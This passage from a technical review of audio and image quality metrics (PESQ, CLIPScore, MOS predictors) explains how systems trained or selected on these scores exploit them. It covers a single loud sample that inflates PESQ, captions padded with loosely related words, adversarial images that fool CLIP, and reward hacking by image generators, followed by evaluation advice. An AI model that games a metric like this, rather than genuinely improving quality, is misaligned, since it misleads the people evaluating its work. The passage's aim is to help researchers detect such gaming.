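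Like the listeners, these predictors also miss wrong words. In one example from *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026), an enhancement system corrupted the content and added meaningless sounds during pauses, but UTMOS still gave the result 4.01 out of 5. *PASE* (2025) notes that researchers at first overlooked invented words and altered voices because common reference-free metrics did not detect them. Scores can also rise when listeners hear no improvement, as happened when Ochiai and colleagues raised four predictors' scores at once by making small changes to enhanced recordings.

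Because each of these metrics misses something, researchers usually combine several for text-to-speech. *AlignDPO* (2026), for example, reports speaker similarity, a predicted MOS, word errors and the share of clips with skipped, repeated or invented words. Human annotators found such faults in 24 of 53 clips from the original system and in 5 of 53 after the full training method. The automatic detector found about 95% of the faulty clips, but only about half of the clips it flagged had a fault. It is useful for choosing which clips a person should listen to, but its raw counts are far too high.

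### Expressive, whispered and sung speech, and music

ITU-T designed PESQ for telephone calls and speech codecs, not for singing or music. The tests that come closest to music used mixed recordings. PESQ did well on speech with background sound in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's study and on dialogue with film-like music in Torcoli and colleagues' tests. Speech was still the main content of those recordings, so the results do not show that PESQ is reliable for songs or instrumental music.

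PESQ's method suggests three ways it might mislead, though these predictions still need testing. Singing a 440 Hz note a semitone too high raises it to 466 Hz, a shift smaller than the 31.25 Hz between the frequencies that PESQ measures. Much of the sound would stay in the same or a neighbouring band, so a wrong note that any listener would notice might lower the score only slightly. PESQ also scales every recording to the same listening level, so it treats a whisper as if it were as loud as ordinary speech, and the faint noise around it as louder than a listener would hear it. Finally, PESQ would register a change in intonation as a difference in some bands, but nobody could tell from the score whether the speaker now sounds bored instead of angry.

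The 2026 URGENT contest included whispered, sung and emotional speech, and used PESQ as one of its metrics. But Li and colleagues do not report how well PESQ agreed with listeners on each kind of voice. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026) used ratings that could settle the question. Listeners rated six systems from the contest on 840 recordings, typically with eight ratings for each output. The contest's final test set also has 840 recordings, of which 480 are real and have no clean original. If it is the same set, only the other 360 could be used to test PESQ, and perhaps few of those contain whispering or singing.

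## When a system is trained or selected on the score

Most of the correlations with human judgments reported so far come from systems that were not tuned to the metric, and they can break down once developers use the score as a target. Goodhart's law describes the problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart first formulated it for monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997.

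One can think of a score as an output's true quality plus an error. A program that searches for high scores uses only the total, so it cannot distinguish a gain in quality from a gain in error.

Developers can optimise for a metric in three ways. They can generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, add the metric to the loss (the quantity that a network learns to minimise), or adjust a single output directly until it scores as high as possible. Selecting the best output only returns something the generator would have produced anyway. Training changes what the generator produces, and direct adjustment can reach any waveform or image, including ones that no generator would make. Methods that search a wider range of outputs can find more that the metric scores wrongly.

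### Picking the best of many outputs

If quality and error both follow normal distributions, keeping the highest-scoring of n outputs raises the expected quality by

gain = r × mₙ

standard deviations. Here r is the metric's correlation with quality, and mₙ is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.8 for 16 draws and 2.8 for 256. CLIPScore's average correlation with human ratings on the literal prompts in T2I-CompBench++ was 0.34. With that value, the best of 16 images is 0.6 standard deviations better than average and the best of 256 is 1.0 better, while their scores are 1.8 and 2.8 standard deviations higher. Picking helps, but the score exaggerates the improvement about threefold.

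Scoring errors can also be rare and large. Suppose one output in 200 has a fault that adds five standard deviations to its score. A set of four outputs contains such a fault 2% of the time, but a set of 256 contains one 72% of the time, and the faulty output will nearly always have the highest score. Picking the highest-scoring output from a larger set can then give a worse result.

In *GLIDE* (2021), using CLIP to choose images improved their match to the caption, which CLIP measures, but did almost nothing for their realism. People compared GLIDE's images with those of OpenAI's earlier generator DALL·E, both with and without CLIP choosing the best of 256 DALL·E images for each caption. Choosing with CLIP raised the share of comparisons DALL·E won from 17% to 29% on caption match, but only from 9% to 11% on realism. With a setting that made DALL·E's images less varied, choosing with CLIP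 lowered its share on realism from 16% to 13%.

### The PESQetarian

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same speech enhancement network on VoiceBank-DEMAND with different losses. One version minimised the mean squared error (MSE) between its output and the clean waveform. Another, which they called the PESQetarian, learned only to maximise PESQ, using the approximation torch-pesq.

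| | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | ESTOI | DNSMOS | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on MSE | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ score alone would have made it state of the art. Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings from 0 to 100 without knowing which version they were hearing. They rated the PESQetarian's output lowest, below the untreated noisy recordings, probably because the network had added high-pitched sounds. Word errors hardly changed and ESTOI, an intelligibility measure, rose, so a check on intelligibility alone would have missed the problem. POLQA and DNSMOS both revealed it.

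To look for further weaknesses, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version to raise PESQ and lower SI-SDR at the same time, which in effect rewarded distortion. It still had the second-highest PESQ, but a speech recogniser got 60% of its words wrong. Its recordings began with a click so loud that the speech after it was inaudible, so the researchers had to cut off the first half second before anyone could rate the rest.

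### How one loud sample raises PESQ

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, normally between −1 and 1. De Oliveira and colleagues took noisy test recordings with 16,000 samples per second and replaced the first sample of each with a large fixed value (666 worked best), leaving all the noise in place. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

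The click exploits the step in which PESQ scales both recordings to the same power. The following calculation is simplified, because it ignores the filter that PESQ applies before measuring power. Take a three-second recording with 48,000 samples and a typical sample size of 0.05. The program adds up the squares of the samples:

without the click: 48,000 × 0.05² = 120

with the click: 120 + 666² = 443,676

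The click makes the program overestimate the recording's power by a factor of about 3,700, so it divides every sample by an extra √3,700, or about 61, which lowers the level by 36 dB. Speech that should enter the hearing model at 79 dB now enters at 43 dB, and noise that was 10 dB quieter than the speech enters at 33 dB.

At that level, much of the noise falls below the threshold of hearing. Two later steps in PESQ probably reduce the penalty for the missing speech. Its correction for filtering can lower the original by up to 20 dB to match the processed version, and missing sound adds nothing to the asymmetric disturbance. PESQ also fails to register the click, because the program multiplies each frame by a window that is zero at its first sample, where the click is.

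De Oliveira and colleagues repaired torch-pesq by estimating the level from the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead of their sum. A single sample out of 48,000 barely changes that percentile. The repaired version's correlation with real PESQ was 0.973. But the repair blocks only the click, and the PESQetarian's high-pitched sounds exploit some other weakness.

They also optimized the audio directly, using a program that adjusted six noisy recordings in 25,000 small steps to raise their torch-pesq scores. The program left the first and last few hundred samples of each recording unchanged to rule out the click.

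| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| torch-pesq | 1.89 | 4.40 |
| PESQ | 1.91 | 3.76 |
| POLQA | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| SI-SDR | 8.5 dB | 0.5 dB |
| DNSMOS | 2.63 | 2.08 |

The clean recording has the highest possible PESQ, so the program could in principle have raised the score by removing the noise. Instead, its output moved further from the clean waveform, and some of the noise became louder. Many other waveforms evidently score nearly as well as the clean one, and the search reached those first. Part of the gain also existed only in the approximation, as the gap between 4.40 and 3.76 shows. For some recordings, real PESQ eventually fell while the torch-pesq score was still rising.

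### Two kinds of PESQ loss

Developers usually combine PESQ with a conventional training loss such as MSE, which keeps the output close to the clean recording. PESQ is difficult to train on because training requires the gradient, meaning how the loss responds to small changes in the output, and this cannot be calculated for several steps in PESQ.

A differentiable PESQ loss replaces or omits those steps, as torch-pesq does. The network then minimises

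total loss = conventional loss + α × PESQ loss

where the developer chooses the weight α. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, the makers of torch-pesq reported poor results from training on its loss alone and recommended combining it with SI-SDR.

The other kind, which the 2019 method MetricGAN introduced, leaves PESQ as it is and trains a second network to predict it. If x is the clean recording, x̂ the enhanced one and Q the real PESQ score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the predictor D learns to minimise

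(D(x, x) − 1)² + (D(x, x̂) − Q)²

and the enhancement network learns to minimise

(D(x, x̂) − 1)²

so it tries to produce speech for which D predicts a perfect score. The two networks train together, and D keeps learning from the enhancement network's latest output.

An earlier experiment shows why D has to keep learning. In *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) trained a PESQ predictor called Quality-Net and then kept it fixed. Briefly training the enhancement network on its predictions raised PESQ from 2.53 to 2.71 on noisy speech from the Voice Bank collection. In a listening test on other material, 15 people also clearly preferred this network's output to that of a network trained on MSE. With longer training, however, the predicted scores kept rising while the real ones fell. The enhancement network had begun to produce sounds unlike any in Quality-Net's training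 data, and Quality-Net's predictions for them were wrong.

Xu, Strake and Fingscheidt (2021), in *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet*, avoided this by training their predictor, PESQNet, and the enhancement network in turns, keeping one fixed while the other trained. PESQ rose from 3.25 to 3.34 on artificial mixtures. DNSMOS rose from 3.60 to 3.65 on the same mixtures and from 3.30 to 3.33 on real recordings. STOI did not change. The same extra training without PESQNet gave a PESQ of 3.26, so longer training does not explain the gain.

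These gains are small and were measured with automatic metrics, not listeners' ratings. Still, this final stage of training worked best with the PESQNet loss alone, in striking contrast to the PESQetarian. One likely reason for the difference is that the enhancement network was already good and changed only in small steps. It also could turn parts of the noisy recording's spectrum down but not up. Fu and colleagues put a similar limit on Quality-Net's enhancement network to prevent added artefacts. The PESQetarian could output any spectrum, including loud high-pitched sounds.

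### Realistic doses of PESQ

In 2026, de Oliveira and colleagues tested systems that combine PESQ with conventional losses. They compared three versions of SB-SGMSE+, which uses a differentiable PESQ loss, with the weight α set to 0, 0.0005 or 0.001. They did not train any of the versions on the second test set, EARS-WHAM, or on similar data.

| | No PESQ loss | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
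| **VoiceBank-DEMAND** | | | |
| PESQ | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| POLQA | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| SCOREQ | 4.34 | 4.39 | 4.27 |
| DistillMOS | 3.90 | 3.78 | 3.73 |
| SI-SDR | 19.4 dB | 13.2 dB | 7.7 dB |
| **EARS-WHAM** | | | |
| PESQ | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| POLQA | 2.98 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| Words right | 86.4% | 84.6% | 83.3% |

Training heavily on PESQ raised the PESQ score by 0.82 on VoiceBank-DEMAND but lowered POLQA, SI-SDR and the scores from both learned MOS predictors. Training moderately on PESQ looks better, since it gave the best POLQA on both test sets and a slightly higher SCOREQ. However, the POLQA result is weak support because POLQA is so similar to PESQ.

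Twelve audio experts compared the versions in pairs and chose the one that sounded better overall. From these choices, De Oliveira and colleagues calculated a strength for each version, with the three adding up to 1. The version without PESQ scored 0.534, the moderate one 0.371 and the high one 0.095. Under their model, listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the moderate one 59% of the time (0.534 / (0.534 + 0.371)) and over the high one 85% of the time. The version without PESQ and the moderate one were close on VoiceBank-DEMAND, and the preference for leaving PESQ out was stronger on EARS-WHAM.

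SEMamba, which uses a MetricGAN-style loss, gave a similar result. The loss raised PESQ by 0.07 on VoiceBank-DEMAND but lowered it by 0.05 on EARS-WHAM. The network that predicts PESQ for the loss was trained only on VoiceBank-DEMAND, and on EARS-WHAM it predicted an average of 1.75 for recordings that scored 2.16. Listeners preferred the version trained without the loss (p = 0.03).

A results table can hide all this if its metrics are not independent. Enhancement papers often report PESQ beside three composite measures, which predict how listeners would rate the speech itself (CSIG), the background noise (CBAK) and the overall quality (COVL). Each is a weighted sum that includes PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues calculated that PESQ accounts for 59% of the variance in CSIG, 69% in CBAK and 91% in COVL. In SB-SGMSE+, the high dose raised COVL from 3.53 to 4.33, but COVL depends so heavily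 on PESQ that this rise adds little independent support for the higher PESQ score.

Learned MOS predictors can also be poor targets. In *Multi-CMGAN+/+*, Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2023) trained enhancement systems on predictions of DNSMOS, in some versions together with PESQ. The best version raised the overall DNSMOS score of real recordings from 2.84 to 3.42. On artificial mixtures, it lowered SI-SDR from 6.6 dB for the untreated input to 3.4 dB, although SI-SDR was part of its loss. Harmless changes such as a small delay can also lower SI-SDR, but Close and colleagues took the drop as a sign of significant distortion. Another version, which combined PESQ with two parts of DNSMOS, had an SI-SDR of 0.1 dB on the mixtures and an overall DNSMOS of 2.80 on the real recordings, slightly below the score without treatment.

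### Captions trained on CLIPScore

Researchers can train a system on CLIPScore without approximating it, because CLIP is a neural network and its gradients are available. They have also used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The clearest results come from image captioning, where readers can see the errors in the captions.

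*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) compared a captioning model trained on CLIPScore with one trained on CIDEr, a metric that counts word sequences shared with human captions. The model trained on CLIPScore had a higher CLIPScore (0.860 versus 0.759) but a much lower CIDEr (11.2 versus 124.9). One of its captions, for a photograph of parked aircraft, ended with "a terminal window motion position area motionn". This fits CLIP's weakness with word order. Extra words loosely related to the picture can raise CLIPScore, and bad grammar lowers it only slightly.

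The captions did contain more information, mentioning more of the background details and objects that human annotators had listed for the same images. To keep this advantage, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added its output to the reward. CLIPScore fell back to 0.793, but the captions became readable again. People preferred them to the CIDEr-trained model's captions 51% of the time and preferred the latter 31% of the time; the rest were ties. CLIP can therefore be useful in a reward if something else penalises the faults it misses.

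*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) measured how training on CLIPScore damages grammar. After training, 99.2% of one model's captions ended in a word such as "of" or "the", compared with 0.3% before. With a larger CLIP backbone, the figure was 34.8%. CIDEr scores fell to about 1 in both cases, but this is less informative because ShareGPT4V, a model that writes long captions, also scored 0. The paper's own metric, a version of CLIP trained further on generated images and captions, worked better as a reward, with only about 1% of captions ending in such words. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) also found repeated words and broken grammar after training on CLIP-based rewards.

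### Images that fool CLIP

*GLIDE* also tested using CLIP to guide image generation. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. With CLIP guidance, each step also shifts the image to make its embedding more similar to the caption's. The alternative, classifier-free guidance, uses no outside model and exaggerates the difference between the generator's own predictions with and without the caption.

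CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the images made with classifier-free guidance. The Elo ratings in *GLIDE*, which rank methods by their wins and losses against each other, imply that people would choose classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance about 62% of the time for matching the caption and 71% of the time for realism. CLIP guidance was still clearly better than no guidance at matching the caption. The researchers suspected that part of its higher CLIP score came from adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a network.

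Such changes can be almost invisible. *FuseDream* (2021) altered a photograph slightly to raise its CLIP score, and the result looked nearly identical but scored much higher. When the researchers tried to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat by maximising the score, the score rose but the picture still showed a dog.

A small, deliberate change to an image can raise CLIPScore a lot, even though saving a JPEG twice, which alters the image by a similar amount, barely affects it. CLIP's 224 by 224 input has 150,528 colour values. If all of them influence the score equally, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, and their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. When every change is chosen to raise the score, the effects add up in full, and the total is about 390 times as large.

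Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match ten texts, each giving the title and artist of a famous painting. They started from a random image and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the lowest of its ten cosine similarities with the texts. The real paintings had cosines between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The finished image, which shows nothing recognisable, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so the image's CLIPScore is about 1.35, far above that of any ordinary photograph.

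Freiberger and colleagues did this even without access to CLIP's gradients. In each of 18,000 rounds, a program generated about 31 candidate images, scored them and used the scores to choose the next candidates. The final image matched or beat the real paintings on nearly every title, with cosines of 0.32 to 0.38. Selection therefore becomes direct optimisation when it is repeated often enough and each round builds on the last.

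The paper links this weakness to the modality gap, the distance between real images and their texts in CLIP's embedding space, which allows unnatural images to lie closer to the texts than real ones do. Reducing the gap made the fooling images less effective.

An image can also score higher if it contains words from its caption. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, studied LAION-2B, a collection of two billion images and captions from the web. More than half of the images contained writing, and these had an average cosine of 0.336 with their captions. When they painted over the words that also appeared in the caption, the cosine fell to 0.299, but painting over random areas of similar size left it at 0.334. The matching words therefore added about 0.035, more than the 0.024 gap between LAFITE's images and real photographs. An image generator given a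 caption about bread could raise its CLIPScore by writing "bread" on the picture, perhaps even if the picture showed something else.

Selecting on the score can affect training data as well as outputs. LAION-2B includes only image-caption pairs with a CLIP cosine similarity of at least 0.28, a threshold that favoured images with their captions written on them. In tests by Lin and colleagues, OpenCLIP, trained on these pairs, responded to written words even more strongly than the original CLIP.

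### Image generators trained on rewards

Training for recent image generators often includes reinforcement learning on reward models, many of which build on CLIP. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and tracked eight metrics. "Reward hacking" means raising a reward without achieving what it stands for.

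Training on HPS, the CLIP-based preference model, produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, while scores on object and prompt-match checks fell. After about 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. Using an object detector as the reward instead produced simple scenes with easily detected objects and lower aesthetic scores. Combining the two made training steadier but did not solve the problem. With every reward, the generator produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other.

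Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models score images with such faults lower, using 202 pairs in which only one image had visible artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic score, which also builds on CLIP, did so in only 42%. ImageReward reached 68%. Hong and colleagues' own detector, a vision-language model given a carefully tuned prompt about artefacts, reached 80%.

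The training also had benefits. On WISE, a separate benchmark, Janus-Pro's realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after training on HPS, and its score for matching the prompt also rose. Adding the artefact detector to the reward raised realism to 0.58 but lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. An imperfect reward can improve a weak generator for some time before the reward's errors outweigh its benefits, so it matters when training stops. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that stopping early prevents the collapse but leaves its causes in place.

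Newer rewards have similar biases. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) found that standard reward models often favour bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and pictures centred on people. In one example, a generator trained with the reward model HPSv3 produced an image that received a high reward but broke specific requirements in the prompt.

### Generators that contain CLIP

A generator can benefit from CLIP's errors even if it was never trained on CLIPScore. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, and many generators were trained on images filtered with CLIP. CLIPScore then evaluates their output with the same CLIP model or a closely related one.

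If a generator's text encoder cuts a long prompt off after 77 tokens, anything described later can appear in the image only by luck. CLIPScore cuts the prompt off at the same point, so leaving those details out doesn't lower the score. A generator with a different text encoder might draw the whole scene and score no higher, or could score lower if the additional objects make the image less like the first part of the prompt.

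Subtler errors may coincide in the same way. Earlier work cited in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* found that CLIP's text encoder gives priority to the objects a text mentions first, and its image encoder to large objects. A generator that uses this text encoder might draw the first object large and neglect the others, and CLIPScore might then miss this. The paper itself concludes that CLIP is probably of little help in guiding generators towards a style, and may even be harmful.

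The increase in score from these shared components is hard to estimate because generators with different text encoders usually also differ in size and training data. LAFITE's high CLIPScore is not a reliable guide to this increase because its training loss used CLIP. A clean test would be to train the same generator with two different text encoders and compare the CLIPScores with human ratings.

### PESQ and CLIPScore as targets

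PESQ compares the output with a particular recording, which limits how far a system can stray, and a perfect copy gets the highest score. The results above show that this is not enough, but it does provide a correct target for training or selection. CLIPScore provides no such target, because the best possible image for a caption is unknown and the images with the highest scores are meaningless patterns.

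PESQ's faults are easier to find and repair than CLIPScore's. Its steps are written out in a program, so researchers could trace the click to one faulty estimate and replace it. CLIP's errors are spread over millions of learned parameters, and correcting them means retraining the model or adding a second check. Listeners can also notice the PESQetarian's high-pitched sounds within a few seconds, while an image with an inflated CLIPScore can look normal.

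Readers who have only a results table can still look for certain patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One score rises while most others fall | The PESQetarian's PESQ was 3.82 but its POLQA only 1.46 | The other metrics may penalise differences nobody notices, as SI-SDR does with delays |
| Generated output scores higher than real examples | Freiberger and colleagues' image had a cosine of 0.54, and real paintings about 0.3 | The real examples may match their captions loosely |
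| The gain disappears on new data | SEMamba's PESQ loss added 0.07 on one test set and cost 0.05 on another | The system may simply have learned from too little data |
| The approximation rises more than the real metric | torch-pesq reached 4.40 where PESQ reached 3.76 | A small gap is normal for any approximation |
| Only related metrics confirm the gain | COVL rose with PESQ, which supplies 91% of its variance | The paper may have left out other metrics for lack of space |

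The contrast between metrics is not always dramatic. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, adding a PESQ loss to SEMamba changed its POLQA, SCOREQ and DistillMOS scores by no more than 0.01. Those scores show no sign of harm, but only PESQ and its composites suggest that the speech sounds better. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that the PESQ score of a system trained on PESQ is no longer directly comparable with that of a system trained without it.

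## Running an evaluation that uses these scores

An evaluation with CLIPScore or PESQ has nine steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Decide whether the score can bear on it.
3. Fix the test set, the random seeds and the software.
4. Collect human judgements on a sample of the material.
5. Check the metric against those judgements.
6. Compare the systems on the same items.
7. Add metrics that fail in different ways.
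8. Ask people again about results that are close or important.
9. Report the results, including any that went the other way.

The first three steps should come before anyone sees a score, so that the scores cannot influence the choice of prompts or metric.

### From a claim to a test set

"Model B is better than model A" is too vague to test. "B's images match our users' prompts more closely than A's" specifies a quality, a kind of material and a comparison. CLIPScore could help test this claim, at least for the main objects in a prompt, but it could not help test whether B's images are more realistic. PESQ could not help test whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, because there is no original recording to compare it with.

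Some narrow claims are better tested with a specialized metric. *MIBE* (2026) tested metrics on images that had to include several given subjects, such as particular people. Twelve existing metrics, including CLIP, agreed only weakly with the choices people made in a blind test. But ArcFace, a face-recognition model, predicted 87.2% of the choices that involved human subjects, slightly more than the paper's own evaluator (85.7%).

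The test set should resemble the material the claim covers. For its human ratings, *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a benchmark for images that contain long texts, sampled 200 prompts in proportion to its domains and subcategories.

The closer two systems are, the more items a comparison needs. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of their 1,000 captions and found that they needed more than 100 captions to reach consistent conclusions about four image generators. They also wrote that competing models require over 500. In the codec study by Mack and colleagues, the average scores of a low-quality and a medium-quality codec still changed when the number of files rose from 10 to 20 or 30.

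Image generators start from random noise, so a second run produces different images. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, gave 1,000 COCO captions to four generators, using three random seeds. On CLIPScore (cosine times 100), PixArt-Sigma beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.02 and 0.13 with two of the seeds and lost by 0.01 with the third. Zhang and Wan take such reversals as a reason to distrust the metric. However, any metric will sometimes reverse the order of two systems that have almost the same average. Researchers should list the seeds in advance, use the same number of seeds for every system and average the scores over them, instead of keeping the best image for each prompt.

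Every system's output should also go through the same software. Zhang and Wan added 1 to the colour values of each image, on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody could see the change, but it moved the CLIPScore of a single image by 0.74 points on average and by 7.30 in the worst case. Some of these shifts may cancel out in an average over many images. But if one system's images pass through an extra conversion, the shifts could all be in the same direction.

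### Asking people about images

Each question should cover only one thing. In *FOCUS* (2025), 50 participants each compared 40 pairs of images and answered "Which image renders all subjects of the prompt correctly?" If both images did so equally well, participants were to pick the one they liked better. The answers therefore don't show how many of the 2,000 choices were based on the subjects and how many on taste. Two separate questions, each with a "no difference" option, would have avoided this.

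The way raters are asked to judge images can change which model wins. For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 108,000 judgements of four image generators. Raters graded how well an image matched its prompt on a scale, judged the match word by word, answered questions about the image, or compared two images side by side. On one of the two prompt sets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second when raters judged word by word (0.86 out of 1) and last when they answered questions (0.76). Stable Diffusion XL had the highest average on one set and Muse on the other, but Stable Diffusion XL's lead over Muse was not statistically significant.

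Wiles and colleagues found that raters agreed less on side-by-side comparisons than on word-by-word judgements or questions, although Otani and colleagues expected such comparisons to be easier and more consistent than ratings of single images. One possible reason is that raters have little basis for agreement when the two images are similar. Side-by-side comparison is still the most direct way to find out which of two systems people prefer, but detailed questions are better for identifying what is wrong with an image.

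Ratings also depend on who the raters are. Otani and colleagues gave the same task to two groups of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Workers whose only qualification was a high approval rate over many earlier tasks rated the realism of Stable Diffusion's images 3.81 out of 5, and they agreed with each other barely more than chance (α = 0.11). Workers with the platform's "Master" status rated the images 2.65 and agreed much more (α = 0.53). Both groups gave real photographs high ratings, so the first group's carelessness mainly inflated the ratings of the generated images.

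Ratings are a better standard for checking a metric when more people rate each image. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated the highest correlation that any model could reach with its ratings of how safe a place looks. It was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. How safe a place looks is very subjective, so fewer raters may be enough for a task like counting cubes.

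With a fixed number of ratings, researchers can compare two systems' averages more precisely by rating more prompts than by collecting more ratings per image, because each new prompt reduces noise from both the choice of prompts and the raters. Three ratings per image on at least part of the sample are still useful for checking agreement. Agreement figures from other studies can't replace this check, since agreement can vary between prompt collections. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three annotators compared sets of images with moderate agreement on two collections of captions (κ of 0.57 and 0.58) but much less on a third collection of prompts (0.33).

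Raters should not know which system made an image. The test program should hide file names, show all images at the same size and randomise both the order of the prompts and which system appears on the left.

### Asking people about speech

The question in a listening test needs the same care. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) points out that "naturalness" is vague and that papers often use the word when listeners were asked about something else. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) asked three questions about each recording: how natural it sounded, whether the speaker was the same as in a reference recording, and whether the accent was the same even if the speaker was not. Its 25 listeners also rated the original human recordings, which shows how highly real speech is rated in that test.

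MUSHRA, the test with ratings from 0 to 100, is a sensitive method for comparing codecs or enhancers when there is a valid original. The versions that listeners rate include an unlabelled copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and a deliberately degraded version, called the anchor. A listener who rates the anchor above the hidden reference either cannot hear the difference or is not paying attention.

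MUSHRA normally uses trained listeners. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) tested whether crowdworkers could do it online. Workers on two platforms ranked the codecs in the same order as in-house experts, and repeating the tests months later gave almost the same scores (r of 0.98 and 0.99). Results became stable at about 15 responses per item on Prolific and about 25 on Mechanical Turk.

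Lechler and colleagues recommend testing at most six versions at a time and using short recordings (theirs averaged 6.4 seconds). They excluded listeners who, on more than 20% of the questions, rated the anchor above the hidden reference or gave all the other versions the same score. The anchor should have the same kind of fault as the systems under test. In a pilot, listeners found an anchor without high frequencies hard to compare with codecs, so they used an old codec at a very low bitrate instead. Jiang and colleagues tested neural codecs with an anchor that lacked high frequencies, which may have made their listeners' task harder.

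When there is no valid original, listeners can rate each recording on its own or compare two systems directly. Listeners can detect finer differences by comparing pairs, but 13 systems form 78 pairs for every sentence, whereas separate ratings need only 13 recordings. As Sach and colleagues describe it, the P.808 procedure for separate ratings begins with a test of hearing and equipment and repeats its training examples at fixed intervals. Some clips contain a spoken instruction to choose a particular answer, which catches people who click without listening. With eight ratings for each of 150 clips in four languages, the margin of error for a system's average was about 0.06. Sach and colleagues advise using native listeners for generative systems, because others may not notice invented speech.

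All recordings should be equally loud, since listeners' ratings depend on volume. Cooper and colleagues also warn against comparing mean opinion scores from different papers, because a rating depends on what else the listeners heard. To claim an improvement over an older system, a researcher has to include that system in the same test.

### Checking the metric on the same material

The simplest check against the human judgements is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the item people preferred. Guessing would give 50%. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) counts a tie in the metric's scores as half a correct answer. Human ties are harder to handle, and *WeGenBench* (2026) warns that a plain accuracy or win rate can be badly biased when people can declare a tie and the metric gives whole-number scores. A safe approach is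 to report the number of human ties separately and calculate accuracy on the remaining pairs.

The accuracy a metric needs to beat chance depends on the number of pairs. *TIT-Score* (2025), which covers long prompts, calculated that a metric has to exceed 50.73% on 12,832 pairs to beat chance with 95% confidence. By the same method, it would need 59 correct answers on 100 pairs. The calculation treats every pair as independent, so the real threshold is higher if the same images appear in many pairs. Beating chance is also a low standard, since a metric with 52% accuracy can do it on a large benchmark and still be useless for choosing between two images.

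Disagreement among raters limits how well any metric can correlate with ratings on a scale, so researchers should compare a metric's correlation with that ceiling. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows that the square of the ceiling estimates the correlation between two runs of the same test. *DNSMOS* (2020), which introduced the learned predictor of that name, reports that two P.808 runs on the same clips correlated at only about 0.5. A perfect predictor would therefore reach about √0.5 = 0.71 on single clips in such a test. When the ratings were averaged over all the clips in a condition, the two runs correlated at more than 0.9, so a metric used to rank systems has to meet a higher standard.

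A metric can correlate well with human judgements overall but poorly for the systems being evaluated. In Lechler and colleagues' test, PESQ correlated with listeners' scores at 0.79 for three conventional codecs but at 0.58 for three neural ones. It also scored the neural codecs too low, which matters when comparing them with conventional ones. The check against human judgements should therefore cover each type of system separately. If the check is used to choose among several metrics, the chosen metric's accuracy should be measured on judgements that weren't used to choose it.

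### Two image models

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether model B matches its users' prompts better than model A. It generates one image per model for each of 300 prompts and scores them with CLIP's ViT-L/14. Scores are cosine similarity times 100, and B's average is 0.4 points higher.

The team compares the two images for each prompt. The 300 differences have a standard deviation of 3.0, so the 95% interval for the average difference is

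0.4 ± 1.96 × 3.0/√300 = 0.4 ± 0.34

or about 0.06 to 0.74. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant.

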